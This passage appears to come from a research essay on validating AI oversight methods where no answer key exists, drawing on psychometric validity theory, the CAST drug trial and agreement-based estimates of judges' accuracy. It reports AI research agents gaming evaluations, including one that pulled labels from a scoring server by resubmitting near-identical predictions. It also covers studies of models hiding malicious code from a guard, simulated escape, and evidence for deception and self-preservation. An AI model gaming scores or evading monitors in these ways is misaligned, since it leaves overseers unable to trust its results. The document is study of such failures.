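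Three of these five transfers worked. Five is too few to estimate a success rate, and all five were between tasks with known answers. Without an answer key for the code task, the researchers would have seen the method's PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but no sign that it was doing harm on code.

### Methods that work only because the task is checkable

Some agents raised the score in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer without consulting the supervisor. Another worked out which language model had written each piece of code and which models tended to make mistakes. Agents also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest.

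One agent extracted labels from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with a single answer changed, then keeping whichever version got the higher PGR. It did this for the five items it was least certain about. Submission limits prevented such tricks only when they were very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

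On the coding task, agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them to see which programs were correct. This is a sensible way to judge code, but it works because the task is checkable, so it would be useless on the uncheckable tasks that oversight methods are meant for. A high score can therefore be evidence that a method depends on being able to check the answers.

Researchers usually look for shortcuts by testing a method on data that differs from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). Wen and colleagues tested mathematics methods on problems from a different source and coding methods on harder problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the datasets still passed. If the most common answer is usually right in both collections of problems, a method that picks the most common answer will do well on both. Passing shows only that a method relies on something the two collections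 share, which a safety assessment may not share.

Anthropic reports that it found and disqualified the entries that skipped the supervisor in this way, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Such inspection may be difficult. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents a benchmark made from 169 records of AI agents working on 13 research tasks, one based on this weak-to-strong problem. The median record contains more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a hack.

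Selecting on a score does not always have this effect, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software, with versions kept or discarded according to a numeric grade. On a family of programming tasks not used for selection, later versions hacked less often than earlier ones, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the improvement. *SpecBench* (2026) similarly found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although even the best still had one. Nearly all the coding agents did well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. On an uncheckable task, developers would have only the visible scores, which were almost the same for all the agents.

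### Does it help to select on several tasks?

Wen and colleagues suggest letting automated researchers work against several datasets at once. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on a different problem. They asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed.

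One team of agents developed methods using a single benchmark for prompt injection, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the distance on that benchmark. On two others the team had not used, the figures were 2.0 and −11.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Three teams each used a different benchmark, and each improved on its own benchmark, but their average improvement on the others was close to zero.

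Results were much better in the main experiment, where agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. This supports inferring performance on some tasks from performance on others, provided researchers select methods using a varied set of tasks. An overseer who has been accurate on stories, code, medical questions and mathematics deserves more trust on a new subject than one tested four times on stories.

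The benefit may level off. For two of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different points in the agents' ranking with an automated audit, in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. On deception, the audit score (where lower is safer) fell from 8.1 for a method near the bottom of the ranking to 5.4 for one near the middle, but the winning method scored 5.7. A higher rank therefore predicted better behaviour in unfamiliar situations only up to the middle of the ranking. The researchers treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each behaviour.

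Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model as the researcher for a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on the audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. But the two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. People supervising a superhuman system would face a much larger gap. Chen and colleagues also caution that their results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

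### Extrapolating from a trend

If the capability gap matters, researchers can vary it, measure how well oversight works at each size, and extrapolate. Engels, Baek and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which treats oversight as a game between a guard, the overseer, and a "Houdini", who tries to get past it. They had many language models play both roles in four games. In debate, the guard was the judge. In a second game, the Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the guard inspected the code. The other two were the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, and a role-play about an AI system escaping from a company.

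From the results they calculated Elo ratings for each model in each role. They then compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game, E, to depend on general ability, g, in three stages:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

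Below g₁, a model is too weak to play. Between g₁ and g₂, its skill rises linearly with slope α, and above g₂ it cannot improve further. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game, where models levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

Developers can use the slopes to judge whether oversight is likely to get easier or harder as models improve. With hidden malicious code, the Houdini's rating rose faster than the guard's, which is worrying. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, the judge's rating rose while the debaters' stayed flat, which favours the overseer. In debates on another set of questions, neither rating changed much.

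Engels and colleagues used these slopes to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities. Three steps with an 80 per cent chance each would give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. They chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. For a target 400 Elo points above the first overseer, their estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for malicious code and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. The debate figure is close to the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing.

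These estimates go beyond the data in several ways. The researchers ran only single rounds and never used an overseen model as the next overseer. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but a model that successfully hides its aim from its overseer becomes the overseer in the next step. The estimates also assume that the straight lines never level off. All the Houdinis were instructed to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it differently. Finally, Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style of reply people like.

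The malicious-code game also shows how a trend can hide a change in the cause of errors. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their malicious programs worked. Among working programs, those by stronger models were no harder for the guard to detect. Once nearly every model can write a working malicious program, this source of improvement will run out. The fitted slope can't be used to predict whether the line will flatten as a result or become steeper because models start to get better at concealment.

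A measured trend is still more useful than a single success, because researchers can test its predictions whenever a stronger model appears. But they can do this only as long as someone can identify who won each game.

### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Medical researchers have long experience with this kind of inference. Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, because that outcome is slow or costly to observe. For example, a heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

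The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 heart-attack patients with frequent extra beats received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient. Patients on the drugs had died at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and their risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. A second trial, of a similar drug, also ended early because of excess deaths.

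The surrogate failed even though the reasoning behind it was plausible and the measurements were accurate. The drugs also made rhythm disturbances more lethal, which a count of extra beats did not measure. An oversight method could fail in the same way. Training debaters might make judges more accurate on questions with known answers, while also making the debaters better at winning with false claims that no judge can check. The accuracy figures would not reflect that harm because they cover only the questions with known answers.

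CAST is a standard example of why doctors should prefer trial results to reasoning about mechanisms, but some philosophers dispute that reading. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the case shows a massive bias caused by the drug industry's financial interests and does not justify a general preference for trials. If Holman is right, it matters who chooses the surrogate. AI companies often both develop an oversight method and choose how to measure its success.

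Doctors may then have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom the trial had no data. A failure can be as hard to generalise as a success, so Anthropic's production trial, for instance, is poor evidence that automated research never transfers to large models.

Doctors could discover the error because deaths are easy to count and the trial could stop when deaths began to rise. An AI system that might cause a catastrophe differs in an important way, because the equivalent trial would be to deploy it and wait to see whether it causes one.

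### Answers that arrive late

Some tasks are uncheckable only temporarily. For these, researchers can record an overseer's verdict now and grade it when the answer becomes known. This has an advantage over a benchmark because nobody could have fitted the overseer or the method to answers that did not yet exist.

Forecasts are the simplest case. An overseer might judge whether an AI system's prediction about next month's experiment is sound, and the experiment then shows whether the prediction was right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing agents on groups of related events, because a safety assessment has to combine many pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. But forecasters need questions that get clear answers fairly soon. Also, a forecast about what would happen if a company released a model can be checked only if the company releases it. If the overseer's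 warning persuades the company not to, nobody learns whether the warning was correct.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking harder questions from research projects that were completed after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have read the results. Non-experts would try to solve the same problems with the model's help, and researchers would compare the non-experts' conclusions with the original teams' findings. These projects involve judgement calls that benchmarks leave out, such as which experiment to run next and how far to trust a surprising result.

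Testing on finished projects has several problems. Newer models have more recent training data, so fewer finished projects are available for testing them. Bowkis and colleagues propose using older models for some experiments, but older models are also weaker, so the capability gap will be less like the one that matters. Finished projects also include only work that people managed to complete. They are not a fair sample of research either because, as Wen and colleagues observe, scientists usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. An overseer who was too optimistic about every idea would look better on published projects than on the full range of attempts.

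Computer-checked proofs extend the approach to work that people cannot judge by reading. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, there was good reason to doubt it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. The proof was also released only as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper to read.

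*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certified the proof after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Two other tools had also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

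People came to understand the proof more slowly than machines checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full set of machine checks was complete by 21 November. A guide to the proof that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems had reached 265 pages by the next day, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. An obvious objection to sandwiching and similar experiments is that they test oversight only on tasks within human ability, and machine checks like these answer that objection.

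Researchers could turn such proofs into a test by giving an overseer the written argument, withholding the result of the Lean check, and then comparing the overseer's verdict with that result. The Riemann proof is hard to use this way because it came without a written argument. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are better suited, since many of them have both a written proof and a complete Lean certificate.

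Even then, known correct cases will accumulate faster than known faulty ones unless people also hunt for errors. A completed Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but an argument that nobody has managed to formalise may be wrong or may just need more work. Like the 722 manuscripts, a test made from these cases would give too high a score to an overseer who approves everything. An overseer who rejects everything would score too well on a test based on the long history of failed attempts on the Riemann hypothesis, even though that overseer would have been wrong in November.

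The larger limitation is that answers that arrive later are mainly for crisp tasks. Researchers cannot use Lean to determine how relevant an experiment on a small deceptive model is to a much larger one. Waiting for the larger model might help, but they would then have to decide whether that model is deceptive, which is the question the experiment was meant to help answer.

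## What does psychometrics do when no adequate criterion exists?

Psychologists faced this kind of circularity long before AI researchers did. Psychometrics measures attributes such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so there is no agreed standard to check a test against. The United States ran into a practical version of the problem when it had to choose aircrew during the Second World War.

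The Army Air Forces used aptitude tests to decide which recruits should train as pilots, navigators or bombardiers. To check whether a test worked, the programme's psychologists needed to know how well the men later did the job. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, calls finding this out the most fundamental problem of the programme and distinguishes three kinds of criterion.

The ultimate criterion is the final goal of selection and training. For a bombardier, this was roughly to hit the target as precisely as possible in combat. An immediate criterion is the first result available, such as whether a trainee pilot passes primary flight training. Intermediate criteria come later and include gunnery scores in advanced training and ratings by superior officers. Thorndike counts even ratings given in a combat zone as intermediate, because the ultimate criterion was how well a man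 fought, not what his superiors thought of him.

The psychologists almost never had the ultimate criterion, which was performance in combat. They reached the combat zones late in the war and found incomplete records that were hard to use. They therefore validated most of their tests against training results, without knowing how closely those results matched combat performance.

A vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school quite well and still be useless for choosing good combat gunners, because it predicts only the part of the grade that depends on skill with words. Testing more men would not reveal the mistake. A larger sample can make up for random error in the criterion, which weakens correlations, but an irrelevant part of the criterion produces repeatable results that are meaningless.

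The psychologists could check school grades against something closer to combat, such as officers' ratings, but then they would have to check the ratings. Thorndike observes that when researchers compare two imperfect criteria, it is often unclear which is the test of the other. This checking ends only when people agree on an ultimate criterion, which they have to do by reasoning about what the job is for, since there is nothing further to measure.

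### Validity without a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate a test when investigators accept neither a criterion nor a body of content as fully adequate. The established kinds of validation needed either a criterion to predict or an agreed body of content from which to sample test questions. Without either, investigators face the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to a more ultimate one. Cronbach and Meehl suggested checking instead whether the test's results match the predictions of a theory of the attribute. They called the attribute a construct, and this kind of validity construct validity.

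They illustrate the procedure with an invented test, X. Researchers tell students that they have failed a psychology exam and measure how much their palms sweat. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with the sweating, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the aim is only to predict sweating, then sweating is the criterion and the correlation needs no further explanation. But if the test's author says that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has a rival explanation. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students may also sweat when told they have failed.

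To decide between the two, researchers need other kinds of evidence. One kind is convergent evidence, which is agreement between measures of the same thing obtained by different methods. X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are. The ratings come from people who know the students, so a quirk of test-taking is unlikely to explain why they agree with X.

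Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track things it should be distinct from. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, test X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. A measure of academic ambition should be related to at least some of these, so they consider it fairly safe to reject the idea that X measures academic ambition.

The remaining results test predictions from a theory of anxiety. Anxious people should think less clearly under stress, and X correlates 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair intellectual performance. Psychiatric groups should also differ, and average scores are highest for patients with an anxiety state, followed by those with depression, people considered normal, and those diagnosed as psychopathic. Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the set of lawlike relations that a theory predicts between a construct,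 other constructs and observations. Nomological evidence is evidence that these relations hold.

The labels "convergent" and "discriminant" come from Campbell and Fiske, who in 1959 introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix for examining both kinds of evidence together.

None of the correlations in the example is impressive alone. A correlation of 0.50 means that X accounts for only a quarter of the variation in sweating (0.50² = 0.25). The case that X measures anxiety rests on the whole pattern of correlations, which a theory of anxiety can explain and a theory of ambition cannot.

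Cronbach and Meehl doubted that researchers could usually reduce such a pattern to a single validity score, but thought they could sometimes set bounds. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 36 per cent (0.60²) is a lower bound on the relevant share, though a tentative one, because the test and the problem may share something besides creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation.

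The same arithmetic could apply to an overseer that scores answers. If its scores correlated at 0.40 with answer length, on a set of answers where length was unrelated to quality, at least 16 per cent of the variation in the scores would be irrelevant to quality.

### How a measure can outgrow its criterion

A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People began to trust the mercury thermometer because it agreed with touch: the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They came to trust it more than touch as they found that different observers got the same reading and that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same point. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why the mercury expands.

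Cronbach and Meehl also use temperature to explain how a measurement can extend beyond the range where anyone can check it. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but they can call both "temperature" because a well-supported theory connects the two measurements to the same quantity.

This suggests that developers lack a tested theory for carrying results from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. A judge's accuracy on short stories supports trust in its verdicts on safety assessments only to the extent that such a theory explains its successes and failures on both. The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues proposed for when debate helps are a small part of one, but they have far less support than the theory of heat, which had made successful predictions across much of physics.

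A failed prediction is hard to interpret because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers may revise the theory, for example by dividing anxiety into several types, but they then have to test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise they could adjust the theory to fit any result.

Cronbach and Meehl give different advice to a test's developers and its users. When good evidence counts against the test, a developer may reasonably guess which part to repair and carry on, but a user should stop relying on the test until someone has resolved the conflict. An AI company that invents an oversight method and then relies on it has both roles, and may be tempted to keep guessing at repairs when it should stop using the method.

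### Validating an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl write that, strictly speaking, we validate "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. People may draw several inferences from one test, some valid and some not. Their example is a questionnaire by the psychologist Edward Strong that compares a young person's interests with those of men happy in various occupations. Most students who scored high for engineering were working as engineers 19 years later. This is evidence for the engineering score but little evidence for the art score, since interest in art may settle later in life. But if thirty of the scores had predicted careers this well, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first, because all the scores rest on the same theory.

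Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, made this idea the basis of a unified view. Psychologists had treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, and test developers could choose whichever was convenient. Messick argues that all the evidence bears on a single question, whether it supports the meaning people give to the scores and the actions they take because of them. "Score" here includes ratings and judgements of objects as well as people, such as the quality of works of art, so the theory also covers verdicts on AI work.

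Assessments can go wrong in two main ways. They may leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or their scores may partly reflect something else, which is construct-irrelevant variance. For instance, a history exam with needlessly difficult wording also tests reading.

Messick divides the evidence for validity into six aspects. The examples from oversight here are additions.

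- Content: the tasks should be relevant to the construct and cover its important parts. A trial of debate that used only short proofs would leave out whatever makes long ones hard to judge.
- Substantive: the people taking a test should really use the mental processes that the theory assumes, which researchers can study by asking them to think aloud. A judge in a debate should be weighing the arguments and not just siding with the more confident debater.
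- Structural: the scoring should reflect how the parts of the construct fit together. If one flaw makes a safety assessment worthless, an average over ten sections is the wrong score.
- Generalizability: the scores should keep their meaning across groups, settings, tasks, occasions and raters.
- External: the scores should be related to other measures as the theory predicts. Convergent and discriminant evidence belong here, together with any evidence from a criterion.
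- Consequential: validation should consider what happens when people act on the scores. Harm counts against validity only if it results from a fault in the measurement, such as either of the two described above.

A case for validity need not include every form of evidence. When a test cannot be checked against a criterion, Messick would give the other evidence more weight and require a compelling argument that it justifies the intended use. Michael Kane developed this idea into an argument-based approach to validation. It is reasonable to excuse evidence that is impossible to get, but a developer can easily abuse this by describing inconvenient evidence that way.

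### Applying the scheme to oversight

When people use an oversight method, the judge is part of the instrument that measures the AI system's work. In an experiment on the method, the judge looks like the person taking the test because the experimenter marks its answers.

| Psychometrics | Oversight | Example from the October proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Test taker | A piece of AI work | The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem |
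| Test and scoring procedure | Oversight method, including the overseer | A debate before a weaker model |
| Score | Verdict | "The proof is correct" |
| Construct | Correctness, or another quality the verdict is meant to report | Whether the proof is valid |
| Criterion | Known answers | A complete Lean certificate, where one exists |
| Construct-irrelevant variance | Anything else that influences verdicts | The polish of the writing |
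| Interpretation and use | The decision that relies on the verdict | Building further results on the theorem |

The comparison is weakest where it equates a construct with correctness. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the laws it appears in, so psychologists who revise their theory of anxiety also change, to some extent, what they mean by anxiety. The validity of the Hilbert proof does not depend on any theory about judges, so developers cannot defend a judge that approved a faulty proof by redefining "valid". Agreement is also less informative for proofs, because any number of judges can approve one that contains an error, whereas if every good indicator of anxiety agrees about a patient, there may be little left to be wrong about.

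A safety assessment is more like a psychological construct. Experts who disagree about what makes an experiment relevant to a future model are using different networks, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that such experts cannot share a validation. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl's modest remedy is that whoever proposes a test should state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

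Another difficulty is that the items an overseer judges are often less independent than the people who take a psychological test. In the anxiety example, each student has a score on X and a measurement of sweating, and the correlation describes differences between students. An overseer's verdicts have to be right about individual pieces of work, so the natural comparison is across those pieces. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew shared a single error, so they are weaker evidence about a judge than three unrelated errors would be.

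AI benchmark researchers usually calculate correlations across models, which can hide errors on individual items. If two judges grade the same 100 answers from each of ten models, and each model gets as many approvals from one judge as from the other, the judges' scores correlate perfectly across models. Yet for a model with 50 approvals from each judge, the two may not have approved any of the same answers.

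Two benchmarks can also correlate closely across models without measuring the same thing, because a model that is better overall will tend to do better on many benchmarks, whatever each one is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant analysis to 56 benchmarks, but its discriminant analysis does not account for this general ability, a limitation noted in the paper.

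### Validity theory in AI evaluation

AI researchers have been slow to adopt these standards. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. For slightly less than half, the developers reported neither a rationale nor evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.

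*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make. Suppose a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra textbook questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim concerns a construct that nobody can measure directly, and the further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

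This approach also keeps researchers from discarding evaluations that support a narrow claim but not a broad one. For example, the hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues are good evidence that debate helps a judge who cannot see a text that the debaters can quote, but they show little about whether it helps a judge evaluate a safety assessment.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends specifying the nomological network before building any benchmark, starting from an established theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning is related to working memory. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. If so, either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory does not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks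 first, because methods for validating them are still immature.

Freiesleben prefers networks to the stricter account of Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Networks look promising in practice partly because researchers can easily give the same model many different tests, which is difficult with people.

### A review that had to do without a criterion

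The clearest recent example of this approach concerns loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess this risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., October 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication.

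They took their types of validity from Salaudeen and colleagues but left out criterion validity because no gold-standard measure exists for any of the eight properties. They also left out the social consequences of testing. They kept construct validity (whether a study measured the intended property), content validity (whether it covered the whole property) and external validity (whether its findings would hold outside the experiment).

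Some studies addressed more than one property, so there were 25 assessments. Three raters marked each one as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each of the three types of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary marks made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result, and mostly reasonable marks made it "highly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

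Uuk and colleagues rated six properties weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated autonomous replication speculative, because one study supported it and another of similar quality contradicted it. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible.

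None of the 25 assessments received the top mark for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties, since they cannot let a model really escape to see whether it can. Their review covers only models released up to mid-2025, which they describe as already a generation behind.

The dispute over situational awareness shows why discriminant evidence matters. A model that recognises a test may understand its situation, or it may remember the questions from its training data. Scores on one situational awareness benchmark also correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in the first sandwiching experiment, so the benchmark may partly measure general knowledge. The study rated highest for validity found that models failed its tests of situational awareness.

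Properties with the same label can have very different amounts of evidence behind them. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation are both "weakly plausible", but seven assessments concern the first and only one concerns the second. Uuk and colleagues doubt that the behaviour in that one study was goal misgeneralisation. Autonomous replication had two studies with better marks for construct validity, but it received a lower label because they disagreed. Under these rules, a property can keep a higher label only because nobody has published a good study against it.

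Uuk and colleagues concede that they cannot validate the rules, which would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. Instead, they published the rules and estimated how the results would change with stricter or more lenient raters. Strategic deception remained at least weakly plausible throughout, while situational awareness ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible. They did not try different rules for combining the marks.

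They also used AI models to list possible weaknesses in each study. The models did not score the studies, and the three raters first analysed each study without the lists. But the raters could see the lists before settling on their scores, so some of their agreement may come from having read the same list.

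## When is agreement between overseers evidence that they are right?

AI judges that learned from much the same text may agree because of that shared training, just as the three raters may have agreed because they could all consult the same list of weaknesses. The value of agreement between measures as evidence therefore depends on why they agree. Two judges may both approve the Hilbert proof because it is valid, or because they overlook the same gap.

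If overseers make their mistakes independently, their agreement is surprisingly informative. We can even use it to estimate how accurate each overseer is without knowing any of the correct answers.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The idea comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true entries. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority view, and estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their entries with those answers. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Statisticians call the underlying model a latent class model because nobody observes which class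 each case belongs to (ill or healthy, valid or invalid).

Hui and Walter published a version for diagnostic tests in 1980. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains that they began with two tests applied to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must work equally well in both, and the tests must be independent once we know whether an animal is infected.

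Let Se be a test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects an infected animal), Sp its specificity (the chance that it clears a healthy one), and p the share of animals infected. The chance that both tests come back positive is then

Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

The first term covers infected animals that both tests catch, and the second covers healthy animals that both wrongly flag. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, each population gives three independent numbers, so two populations give six. This matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two infection rates. With R tests, Hui and Walter's condition for having enough data is at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. For three tests this is 3/3 = 1, so a single population is enough.

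A developer could apply this to two judges and two batches of proofs, one with more faulty proofs than the other. But each judge would have to be equally accurate on both batches, which is unlikely if the batch with more faults is also harder to read.

### Three judges and no answers

Suppose three judges rule on the same large set of proofs, half of them valid. Each judge has a fixed accuracy (p₁, p₂ or p₃) that is the same for valid and invalid proofs. The judges also err independently, so a mistake by one on a given proof doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

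Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. For the first two, the rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how much better a judge does than guessing. It is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a judge who is never wrong. The other two pairs of judges have equations of the same form, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies.

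Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the proofs, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the other two accuracies 0.8 and 0.7.

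However, 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Judges this bad would agree as often as the good ones, because two judges who are usually wrong usually give the same wrong verdict. We can't rule this out from the votes, so we have to assume that the judges are better than chance. That assumption is normally reasonable, but it is less safe on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people can share a mistake, as physicists in 1880 did about the aether.

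Independence is an even riskier assumption. Suppose that on 20 per cent of the proofs all three judges fall for the same trick and give the same wrong verdict, while on the rest they behave as before. Judges 1 and 2 now agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.792 of the proofs, and the other two agreement rates rise to 0.728 and 0.696. From these rates, the equations give accuracies of about 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78, all higher than before. The true accuracies have fallen to 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56, so the weakest judge is now barely better than chance.

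A much better situation would produce the same votes. Suppose 20 per cent of the proofs are so easy that all three judges get them right, and the judges behave as before on the rest. Their overall accuracies are then 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76.

| | Independent errors | Same wrong verdict on 20% of proofs | Same right verdict on 20% of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (judges 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.792, 0.728, 0.696 | 0.792, 0.728, 0.696 |
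| Estimated accuracy (judges 1, 2, 3) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.91, 0.85, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.85, 0.78 |
| True accuracy (judges 1, 2, 3) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 |

Because half of the proofs are valid, the last two columns have the same overall pattern of votes, not just the same rates of agreement. No calculation from the votes alone can distinguish a panel with a shared blind spot from one that had some easy cases. Adding judges does not help if they share the blind spot.

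The same problem arises in medical statistics. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the independence assumption often fails because different tests measure the same biomarker, or because they all do worse on mild cases. Ignoring this dependence can bias the estimates. Newer models allow for some dependence, but the analyst has to know which tests are related, ideally by understanding how they work.

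*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adapts the approach to a language model that rates the same item several times. It adds one parameter for the correlation between the repeated ratings, and shows that a statistical model without this parameter gives biased and overconfident estimates. The parameter keeps an analyst from treating ten repeated ratings as ten independent opinions. But to estimate the judges' accuracy from their votes, the analyst still has to assume something about what causes the correlation.

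### How similar are the mistakes of AI judges?

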